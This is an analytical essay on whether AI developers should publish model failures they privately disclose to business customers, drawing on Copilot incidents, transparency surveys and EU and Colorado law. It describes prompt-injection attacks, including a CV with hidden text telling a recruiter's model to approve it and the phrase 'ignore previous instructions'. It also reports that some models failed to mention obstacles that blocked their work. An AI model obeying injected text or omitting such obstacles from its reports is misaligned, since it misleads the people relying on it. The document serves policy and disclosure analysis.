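# Should AI Developers Publish the Model Failures They Disclose to Business Customers?

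## The question and the terms it needs

AI developers train models and sell access to them to other businesses, many of which build the models into products for the public. Developers learn how their models fail from their own tests and from outside reports, and they tell their business customers about some of these failures. Not all of this information reaches the people who use the finished products. Should the law require a developer that warns its business customers about a fault to warn everyone else as well? Carmakers, chipmakers, drug companies and software firms have all had to settle some version of this question, but it is still largely open for AI models.

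Suppose a bank buys access to an AI company's model to build a chatbot that answers clients' questions about accounts, cards and loans. It connects the model to its table of fees and puts the chatbot in its app under the bank's own name. Some months later, the AI company writes to its business customers, including the bank, to warn them that when the model reads from a long table, it takes a figure from the wrong row in about one answer in 200. The wording of the answer gives no sign of the mistake. The company is working on the problem and advises businesses, until it is fixed, to have ordinary software look up any figure a client might act on. The bank schedules the change for the next quarter. Before then, a client asks what it costs to repay a loan early, gets the wrong figure, and bases a decision on it. The client does not know about the letter, has no contract with the AI company,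 and may never have heard of the company.

The fault is hypothetical, but the arrangement is common enough. OpenAI's *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026) describes an assistant that Itaú, a Brazilian bank, built on OpenAI's models. About 300,000 customers had it in the first phase, and the bank aimed to reach all its customers by the end of 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that outside suppliers accounted for a third of AI uses in British finance.

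The AI company in the example is the developer, a company that trains an AI model and offers it to others. The bank is a business customer, a company that buys access to a model and uses it at work or builds it into its own product. The bank is also an integrator because it has built a product with the model. A law firm whose staff use the same model to summarise documents would be a business customer but not an integrator. The client is an end user, a person who uses the product or is affected by it and has no contract with the developer. End users include people who never use the chatbot, such as the guarantor of a loan whose terms it misquotes.

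The European Commission's *Article 3* shows that the EU's AI Act divides the chain a little differently. A "provider" develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A "downstream provider" builds a model into an AI system, and a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The bank could be both a downstream provider and a deployer. The client is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The article has no separate term for them.

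A known failure is a repeatable fault in a model's behaviour that its developer has confirmed. This excludes a strange answer that nobody can reproduce and a complaint that the developer has yet to check. The term is narrower than "flaw" in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting system. *FLARE-AI* defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not a developer has confirmed them. It reserves "incident" for a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. The bank's letter describes a known failure even if no client has yet lost money. If a client repays a loan because of a wrong figure and loses money as a result, that is an incident.

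Developers have considerable discretion over which failures they confirm. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies on reported flaws, quotes the travel company Skyscanner as calling some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models" (LLMs, or large language models, are the models behind most chatbots). Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact. A rule that covers only confirmed failures will miss any behaviour the developer regards as normal, however many people it affects.

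A private notice is a message about a known failure that a developer shares with business customers but does not publish. The letter to the bank is one, and so would be a call from an account manager or a page behind a customer login. A duty to publish is a legal requirement that developers make public the known failures they tell business customers about. It would not require them to look for failures or to publish those they have told nobody about.

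### Jailbreaks, reliability failures and usage caveats

Private notices can carry quite different sorts of information, and the case for publishing may not be the same for each.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. In the bank's case, it might be a paragraph that makes the chatbot write convincing scam emails in the bank's style. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) single out "universal" jailbreaks, which work consistently across a wide range of harmful requests. Anyone who reads the text of a working jailbreak can use it until the developer blocks it, so publishing the text can help attackers. A developer can instead disclose only that the jailbreak exists, which is much less useful to an attacker.

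Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, raises the same difficulty. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The victim here is the business customer or its client, and may not know that the attack took place.

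Reliability failures happen in ordinary use, without an attacker, and do harm because people do not expect them. The misread fee table is a realistic example. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, in part on a simulated airline customer-service desk, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Knowing about such a failure protects a client, who can check the figure before acting on it. However, the line between reliability failures and jailbreaks is not perfectly clean. If a certain way of asking for a refund reliably produced one that was too large, customers would first trigger the failure by accident, but some would soon do it on purpose.

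A usage caveat is a warning not to rely on a model for a given task or under given conditions. One example is the AI company's advice to get fee figures from ordinary software rather than the model. David C gives a more general caveat, that an LLM may be the wrong tool where a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk from prompt injection. Usage caveats resemble the AI Act's "instructions for use", which the Act defines as information for the deployer. They contain little that an attacker could exploit, though they may matter a great deal to a client deciding how far to trust the product.

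One letter can contain all of these. The bank's letter describes a reliability failure and adds a usage caveat, and it could easily have described a jailbreak too. A rule that treated jailbreaks differently would therefore have to apply to individual parts of a notice.

### Why model failures are hard to list

An ordinary software bug is fairly easy to list. An entry can give the product, the affected versions, the conditions that trigger the bug and the version that fixes it, and a reader with the same software can usually check whether the entry applies. In a register of model failures, meaning a public, searchable list of known failures, every one of those fields would be hard to fill in.

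Model failures occur with some probability. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and, where the model allowed it, set the "temperature" to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words. Results still varied between runs because of factors such as arithmetic rounding and server load. To measure consistency, they averaged (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which a model succeeded at a task. A model that always succeeds at a task, or always fails, scores 1 on it. A model that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time would score 0. All 15 models had low consistency by this measure. The study covers two sets of tasks and models released up to mid-2026, so newer models may do better. A model that succeeds at a task on some runs and fails on others is awkward to describe in a list of failures.

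Suppose the bank's fault gives each table question an independent one-in-200 chance of a wrong figure. A tester who asks 100 such questions has about a 61% chance of seeing no error, and may well report that the fault does not exist. Yet if 300,000 clients ask one such question each, about 1,500 of them will get a wrong figure. A useful entry would therefore have to give the error rate and the conditions under which the developer measured it.

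Those conditions include the wording of the question. Rabanser and colleagues also gave the models each task in five paraphrases, along the lines of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Rephrasing affected some models much more than others, and the newest showed only modest improvement. Oddly, most of the models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool timing out. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, reports that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples in the prompt but may still react to phrasing, the order of turns in a conversation, the output format and the tools available. The bank's chatbot might misread the table when a client asks about "early repayment" but read it correctly when the client asks about "paying off" a loan. No developer can list every phrasing, and listing only the ones it tried may give false reassurance about the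 others.

It also matters which version of a model an entry describes, because an update that improves a model on average can still break things that used to work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these cases "negative flips". In one of their examples, the older version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and the newer one answered with the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the older versions had solved between 43 and 125, depending on the model, and each update broke between 10 and 17 of those. No single signal predicted the flips across all tasks and updates. The models were small and had open weights, so these rates may not apply to the large commercial models that a bank would buy. But updates to those models probably also break things that used to work, so a failure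 marked "fixed" for one version could return in the next.

Customers may not know that the version has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central record of which dated version each general name currently pointed to. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases of the underlying model over nineteen months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in a published safety test. Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same, if the company alters its standing instructions, its safety filters or how it routes requests.

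Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, may have observed a change of this sort. A database function written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the infrastructure. They used 25 prompts and ran each a handful of times, so the result could also be due to chance, and they acknowledge that customers usually cannot tell the two apart.

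How a person reaches a model also matters. Microsoft's cloud service, for example, adds a default content filter that customers don't get when they buy the same model directly from OpenAI. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the access route and the user's location, but most of the reporting forms in that study collected only the model's name. The bank's client could not tell from an entry with only that name whether the bank's chatbot had the flaw. Better labels are feasible. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, gives each deployed version a unique code computed from its contents, so a tester can later check that nothing has changed.

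The last difficulty is that prompt injection is hard to fix. David C compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can properly fix SQL injection by using queries that keep commands and data separate. An LLM doesn't separate them, because it treats all its input as text from which to predict the next piece of text. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" does little good because an attacker can reword it in endless ways. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that the people who build these systems have to limit the damage it can do.

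Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful about jailbreaks. They write that a developer that learns of one can usually fix it. They dispute Google's position that such repairs take long, cross-disciplinary work, noting that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both views can be right, because a developer may block a particular attack, or a family of them, without removing the weakness that made it possible. Reliability failures may also be only partly fixed. If an update cuts the bank's error rate from one in 200 to one in 2,000, 150 of those 300,000 clients still get the wrong fee.

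Longpre and colleagues note that some flaws affect many companies' models, so a developer that publishes a jailbreak for its own model may be publishing one that works on its competitors' models too.

### Four possible answers

The law could let developers tell only their customers, in which case the bank's clients would learn only what the bank chose to pass on. It could also make developers send each private notice to a regulator, which would not have to release it. It could make them publish the full notice on a public register the day the bank receives it. Or it could have them publish in stages, with customers told first under an embargo (an agreed period in which everyone who knows of a flaw keeps it secret while the developer prepares a fix) and the public told afterwards, perhaps in less detail.

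## What business customers are told and what the public learns

Developers currently decide case by case whom to tell about a known failure, within the limits of their contracts and the law, and their practice does not match any one of these answers. They can choose from several channels, some of which reach only customers. The others are open to anyone, although few members of the public would know where to look.

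### Private channels

Service alerts are the best-documented private channel. Companies that sell software by subscription usually give each customer's administrators, the IT staff who manage its account, a portal with notices about faults and planned changes. On 20 August 2025, Microsoft announced that Copilot Chat, the chatbot in its Microsoft 365 office software, would get its own listing in two parts of its portal, Service health and the Message center (Microsoft, 2025). Administrators can read an alert as soon as Microsoft posts it, but the employees who use the chatbot normally can't see the portal and depend on administrators to pass the news on.

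Some administrators make Microsoft's alerts public. In June 2026 Cardiff University's status page relayed a Microsoft notice that Copilot Chat might produce an error message or "low-quality or inaccurate responses", according to a copy on IsDown (2026), a site that collects status pages. On Microsoft Learn, the company's public help site, a user pasted in the text of another alert because the fault it described seemed to persist. Between 11 July and 4 August 2025, Copilot had given some people broken links to files it had generated. Other websites routinely republish Microsoft's notices. Microsoft addresses these alerts to administrators and does not publish them itself, but a determined outsider can read many of them.

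Large customers usually also have a named contact at the supplier, such as an account manager or a support engineer. This person can brief them by phone or email, before a written notice exists or long after it is sent, and can choose which customers to brief. These conversations leave little record. The closest documented example is from 18 February 2026, when Microsoft said it was contacting "a subset" of the users affected by a Copilot fault, according to the technology news site The Stack.

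A customer may also receive documents under a confidentiality agreement, typically during the security checks before a purchase. Software suppliers commonly share auditors' reports this way, along with summaries of penetration tests, in which a supplier pays specialists to try to break into its systems. The customer's security, legal and purchasing staff read these documents but generally may not pass them on. AI developers may include known model failures in such documents, but there is no public evidence of how often they do. There is also no public evidence that large customers receive lists of working jailbreaks, and a developer would have a good reason not to share such a list, because each additional reader could leak it.

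Early-access programmes let selected outsiders use a model before the public can. Google has described a process that may start with internal testing, move on to "trusted testers" outside the company and then open to a small portion of users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes this description and reports that seven of the 13 developers it studied disclosed the stages of a release. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave outsiders specialised access and roughly how many had it. General access does not always follow. In November 2026 OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Early users can discover failures, and a developer can warn them about failures it has already found. The public will learn of these later only if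 the developer or a tester publishes them.

### Public channels

Developers normally publish a system card, a public report on a model's tests, abilities and risks, when they release the model. Anyone can read it, including the bank's client in the earlier example, but most readers are researchers, journalists and technical customers. If the developer confirms a failure three months after release, the card will not include it unless the developer issues a revised version. Some developers publish no test results at release. Wan and colleagues found that four of the 13 companies they studied (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested their leading model's risks before release and reported the results when it came out.

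Developers continue to update change logs after a model's release. These are dated lists of what the developer has altered, read mainly by programmers who build on the model. All 13 companies in the index had one, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not explain how they number and retire versions, so a programmer may struggle to tell which version an entry applies to. Change logs are also poorly suited to reporting failures that the developer has not yet fixed, because there is no change to record.

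Status pages show nearly in real time whether a service is running, so they work well for reporting outages. A model that responds promptly with the wrong fee will usually be listed as working normally. The Cardiff notice is rather unusual because it mentions inaccurate answers.

Software security flaws have their own public catalogue, the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each flaw a number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Its main readers are security staff, and an entry usually appears once a fix is ready. For example, CVE-2026-42824 is a Copilot flaw that researchers at the security firm Varonis discovered and named SearchLeak. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files*, an attacker could have used it to steal emails and documents with a single click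 by the victim. Outside researchers also publicise flaws through the press. In June 2025, Microsoft told Fortune that it had already fixed EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw reported to it by the firm Aim Security, and that no customer had been harmed. The bank's misread fee table would not qualify for a CVE number, because that error can happen without an attack.

Incident databases collect reports of AI systems that have caused harm or come close to it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that gathers news articles and uses AI to summarise and classify them. The AI Incident Database also relies on published reports. Both make known incidents easier to find and compare, but they don't include private notices that no journalist, researcher or customer has written about.

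### Copilot and the confidential emails

An alert that Microsoft posted in February 2026 is a rare example of a private notice that became public. For some weeks early that year, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder, even when the company had set a data loss prevention policy, a rule that tells software not to use labelled material. When the rule works, Copilot Chat can tell a user that a relevant email exists but will not reveal its contents. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365 for administrators, confirmed this in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) by sending a confidential message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asking Copilot about the project.

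Microsoft alerted administrators to the fault on 3 February 2026, under the reference CW1226324. A log of the alerts, obtained by The Stack, shows that Microsoft identified an error in its code and started sending out a fix within three hours of first recording the problem. About a week after the first alert, Microsoft added that the fault dated from 21 January, 13 days before that alert. Redmond magazine writes that customers first reported the fault on 21 January, but The Stack could not establish whether the date marked the first reports or a software update that had caused the fault. If it marks the first reports, the fault began earlier.

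A specialist site probably made the fault public on 13 February, ten days after the alert, and the wider press probably picked it up on 18 February, 15 days after the alert and four weeks after the date Microsoft gives for the fault. Redmond's article appeared on 13 February, and Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* (2026) credits his site with spotting the alert first. The Stack instead credits BleepingComputer, a security news site, and CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* dates that site's report to 18 February. The OECD database entry, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), has the same date.

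Redmond's organisation was among those affected, but he learned of the fault from a reader's comment on his website, not from Microsoft's alert. If a specialist in the software missed an alert about his own account, many ordinary administrators probably missed it too. Microsoft's first alert referred to Copilot Chat "improperly summarizing email messages" without mentioning confidential labels, and The Stack suggests that this bland description was why the alert attracted so little notice. A later version, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026), did mention the labels.

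At least one large customer, the National Health Service in England, alerted its staff through a support dashboard, according to TahawulTech, which relays a BBC report. The NHS told the BBC that any draft or sent emails Copilot had processed would have stayed with the people who wrote them, and that the fault had not exposed patient information.

Microsoft gave reporters a similar account. It said that Copilot had returned content only from emails the user had written, that nobody had gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see", and that its access controls had remained intact. It accepted that Copilot was meant to exclude such content and said it had updated the settings for business customers worldwide. This is a fair answer to the fear that colleagues could read each other's drafts, but it is less satisfying for a company that had applied the labels specifically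 to keep certain material away from an AI system. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left customers' organisations. TechInformed adds that public copies of the alerts do not state when the defect entered the software, how many customers it affected or how many emails were processed. The log shows a fix under way on 3 February, which seems to weaken Neowin's complaint that Microsoft hurried only once the media took an interest.

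A duty to publish would have made the alert public ten days before Redmond's article. It is doubtful that this would have helped anyone, because the first version was so vague that even its intended readers overlooked it.

### Copilot and the missing log entries

Six months earlier, Microsoft had dealt with another Copilot fault without telling anyone. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, by Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, describes what happened. An audit log automatically records who opened which file, and companies use it to investigate leaks and satisfy regulators. It should also record when Copilot opens a file to summarise it for an employee. On 4 July 2025 Korman noticed that if he asked Copilot to summarise a file without giving a link to it, the log entry was empty. An employee planning to take documents to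 a competitor could have used this on purpose. Korman had found it by accident while testing one of his company's products, so other people had probably triggered it by accident too.

Korman reported the fault to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had already changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still showed that its staff were trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it did not plan to disclose the fault. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year before.

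Microsoft's reasons are known only through Korman's quotations from their correspondence. Microsoft first said that it gives CVE numbers to fixes "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that it would install this one automatically. When Korman pointed out that this did not match its published policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical", and that flaws rated important did not get a number. Korman concedes that the second reason fits the policy, though he thinks the policy is wrong. The SearchLeak case supports his reading of the policy. Microsoft fixed that flaw, which Windows Report describes as critical, on its own servers too. Customers had nothing to do, yet the flaw received a CVE number.

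The first reason is weak because an automatic fix doesn't restore the entries already missing from last month's log, so customers still had something to do. A hospital that relies on the log to show who has opened patient files might want to check for gaps, warn its regulator or treat an old investigation with more caution. It can do none of this if it doesn't know that the log was wrong.

Most other accounts go back to Korman. Heise's *AI assistant*, a German news report, describes his discovery and confirms that Microsoft informed neither the affected customers nor the public. The AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces his post, and the OECD's entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), summarises press articles from the days after the post appeared. Korman's company sells security products and benefits from the attention, but the flaw itself isn't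 in much doubt because Microsoft rated it and fixed it. It is less certain that Microsoft never told anybody, since it may have briefed some customers later without saying so publicly.

Within weeks, a related fault appeared in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. It failed to log certain changes that administrators made to agents, such as changes to who could use them. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) dates the gap from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported the fault to Microsoft on 2 September. Microsoft rated it important and had restored the logging by 5 October. Datadog described the fault publicly in March 2026. By then, the tool was again sometimes failing to log two of the four types of event Datadog had reported.

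A duty to publish what developers disclose to business customers would not cover the audit-log fault, because Microsoft sent no private notice about it. The duty could also discourage developers from warning customers, since each warning would become a public admission.

### A failure that OpenAI published at release

Developers sometimes publish a reliability failure without outside pressure. In November 2026, OpenAI announced two new models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It reported that they scored about the same as an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but on two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said that extra instructions it had put into Codex,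 its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

Much like the AI company's letter in the bank example, this described the failure and a way to reduce the harm, but customers and the public got the information at the same time. Publishing it gave little help to attackers and was useful to anyone who relies on such a model. Someone who asks a model to reconcile a year's invoices and gets back a total that looks complete now has a reason to ask whether the model could open all the files.

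The announcement helps some readers more than others. A programmer who uses Codex gets the extra instructions automatically. A company that builds its own product on the same models would presumably have to write similar instructions itself, and that product's users benefit from the disclosure only if they know which model it runs on. OpenAI also found this failure before release, when it was about to publish a long account of the models anyway. When a failure turns up months later, the developer has no obvious place to report it and must decide whether to publish something separately.

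### What the transparency surveys measured

The two recent surveys that people often turn to first on this subject are useful, but neither compares what developers tell business customers with what they tell the public.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can build products on. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven reported on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on another six from public documents. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by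 almost ten points.

Companies scored about 41 out of 100 on average. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. Companies earned 32% of the available points on risks, against 40% on capabilities. The five risk indicators measure whether a company lists the risks it considered, tests for them before release and publishes the results, lets outsiders repeat the tests, and names the outside bodies that examined the model. Only IBM published a risk test in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell models, whereas published risks might help an injured customer sue.

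The table shows the percentage of available points each company earned on risks and on two other topics. "Monitoring after release" includes whether the company discloses security and misuse incidents and how outsiders can report flaws. "Safeguards for products" covers protective measures and guidance for those who build on the model.

| Company | Risks | Monitoring after release | Safeguards for products |
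|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI21 Labs | 60 | 71 | 100 |
| OpenAI | 60 | 71 | 100 |
| Anthropic | 60 | 57 | 100 |
| Writer | 40 | 86 | 100 |
| Amazon | 40 | 57 | 100 |
| Google | 20 | 43 | 100 |
| Meta | 20 | 29 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0 | 43 | 80 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Average | 32 | 43 | 75 |

Companies publish far more about how to build safely on their models than about how the models performed in risk tests. Google earned every point for safeguards but only one of the five for risks. This suggests that companies often publish general usage caveats already, but publish specific failures much less often.

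Companies that sell mainly to businesses were not generally more secretive than others. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are all in this group. Wan and colleagues think they scored well because business buyers take on a model's risks and ask for evidence first. Amazon, which they also classify as business-focused, scored only 39. Microsoft, the maker of Copilot, has no score because it was one of seven companies that declined to take part. One company, which the researchers do not name, declined because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for firms that focus on business customers.

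The fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 partly reflects changes to the index. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the previous indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter, so a company could have published the same information in both years and still lost points. Half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024, when those reports had made a lot of new information public. Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing the computing power it used for training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports the decline, but it draws on this index rather than on separate measurements.

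The most recent edition listed on the official page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is from December 2025. It covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Newer models have long since surpassed these, and company practices may have changed as well.

The other survey is the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), written by Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups. They reviewed more than 150 public documents, from research papers to web pages, to see how well 13 model providers were documenting the effects of their models (AIhub, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). The review covered four practices: sharing information on how people use the models, supporting research on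 social effects, reporting incidents and breaches of policy, and sharing user feedback. On incidents, Pratt and Tanjaya judged that the leading companies had made moderate progress and the rest limited progress.

The report also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on sharing information "behind closed doors". That may well be true, but Pratt and Tanjaya could not have established it from the public documents they examined, which don't show how much companies share in private or whether the amount is growing. The warning is better read as a reason for doing the survey than as a result of it. The review does support the narrower conclusion that the public has more information than before on how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Pratt and Tanjaya also found that providers sometimes report security incidents voluntarily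 but often overlook wider harms to users, and that providers put more effort into collecting feedback on security than on other safety concerns. This fits the pattern in the public channels, where there is a catalogue for flaws that an attacker can exploit but none for errors such as a wrong answer about a fee.

The report dates from 29 April 2026, and Partnership on AI's *Resource Library* listed no newer edition up to late July.

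### Why nobody knows the size of the gap

Outsiders see private notices mostly when they leak, a customer reposts them or a journalist obtains them. The notices that become public this way are unlikely to be typical. One about confidential emails is more likely to attract coverage than one about a slightly higher error rate in Portuguese, which might never be mentioned outside the customer portal. Security firms found several of the Copilot faults, and they look for the kinds their customers pay to prevent. The known cases could be most of the important ones or a tiny fraction of them.

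Microsoft's prominence among the known cases does not show that it is more secretive than its rivals, because it also has many business customers, a central portal and a community of specialists who write about its alerts. A developer that warned its customers only by telephone would leave far less evidence, so it could look more open.

The email and audit-log cases show how a large supplier handles faults in an AI product, but they are weaker evidence of how a developer handles a failure in the model itself, such as the misread fee table. Microsoft builds Copilot on models from OpenAI and others. It traced the email fault to its own code around the model and has not publicly explained the cause of the audit-log fault. The Cardiff notice comes closer because it concerned inaccurate answers, but Microsoft treated the problem as an infrastructure fault. No well-documented case shows a developer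 warning business customers about a model's own behaviour while keeping the warning from the public. It is reasonable to infer that this happens, because the channels exist and developers often confirm failures after release.

A researcher with an administrator's login could make a partial count, at least for Microsoft, by listing every Copilot alert over six months and checking how many had also appeared in a change log, a CVE entry or the press. Calls from account managers and documents shared under confidentiality agreements would be much harder to count, because only the developers and their customers have the records.

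## What AI law requires developers to tell customers and the public

No AI law in force in the European Union or the United States appears to require developers to publish the known failures they disclose to business customers. Some laws require developers to describe a model's limitations to the companies that use it. Others require them to publish risk reports, but these mostly cover disasters and would leave out an error such as a wrong fee.

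### The EU's AI Act

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose" models, the Act's term for foundation models, to write documentation for companies that intend to integrate these models, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them meet their own duties under the Act. The bank in the earlier example is entitled to it because it built a chatbot, but a law firm whose staff only use the model is not. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they are advanced enough for the Act to class them as posing "systemic risk".

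The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what the documentation must contain, and it has no entry for limitations or failures. It covers the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs, the licence and the training data. A developer could complete every item without disclosing that its model misreads fee tables, a limitation any bank would want to understand. However, the list is only a minimum, so the general wording of Article 53 could still require the developer to describe the fault.

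A code of practice, drawn up by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, gives more detail. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency rules.

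The transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani, of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a Model Documentation Form that developers can fill in. The form has no item for known failures. In the two closest items, a developer can describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, and either the kinds of product the model suits or the kinds it should not go into. A developer can therefore complete both items correctly by writing that its model is good for customer support and data analysis, without giving any usage caveats.

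Beyond the form, Measure 1.2 of the code requires the developer to answer an integrator's request for more information if the integrator needs it to understand the limitations that matter for its product. The developer must answer within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The bank could ask how often the model misreads tables of more than 50 rows, but it would have to think of the question. The developer must also keep its documentation current, but the code sets no deadline for telling integrators about a fault the developer discovers after release.

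The bank would also have to be careful about how it used the answer, because Article 53(7) applies the Act's confidentiality rules to anything obtained under the article. Oliver and Bommasani take this to mean that anyone who receives information from the form must respect its confidentiality, especially where it includes trade secrets or confidential business information. The bank could presumably still tell clients that its chatbot sometimes gets fees wrong, since that is a fact about its own product, but forwarding the developer's letter would be riskier. Under the code, signatories are only "encouraged to consider" whether they can disclose some or all of the documentation to the public.

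Even the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives this information only on request. It must state the legal basis for its request and ask only for what it strictly needs. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the office without being asked, but the Act reserves that term for events such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights, so a client's overpayment on a loan would rarely qualify.

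The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the amendments neither suspend nor defer the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking those duties.

The amendments did postpone a rule that deals more directly with known failures. The Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding who gets credit. Companies that supply such systems will have to give deployers instructions for use that state how accurate the system is and describe known circumstances in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The original 2024 text also requires most of these suppliers to enter the instructions in a public EU database, where a loan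 applicant could in principle read them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products such as medical devices.

A chatbot that answers questions about fees would probably not count as high-risk. Since August 2026, its users have had a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, but they have no right to know what faults its developer has found in it.

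### Colorado's two acts

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American AI statute, SB 24-205, but replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 act concerned systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system unlawfully treats people worse because of their race, sex, age or another protected trait.

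That act would have required developers to give deployers documentation of a system's known or reasonably foreseeable limitations. Developers would also have had to post a statement on their websites summarising the high-risk systems they offered and how they managed the risk of discrimination. A developer that learned its system had caused discrimination, or probably had, would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

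The 90-day rule would have required developers to send the same warning to customers and a regulator, but only about discrimination. The public would have seen much less. For example, a developer could have written in its website statement that it tested its hiring software for bias every quarter without disclosing that the last test had found bias.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public services. From 1 January 2027, a developer must tell each deployer about the tool's "known limitations", including known risks and the circumstances in which it should not be used. That wording fits known failures and usage caveats fairly well, and it is not limited to discrimination.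 If the limitations change, the developer must notify deployers "within a reasonable time", which could mean a week or three months.

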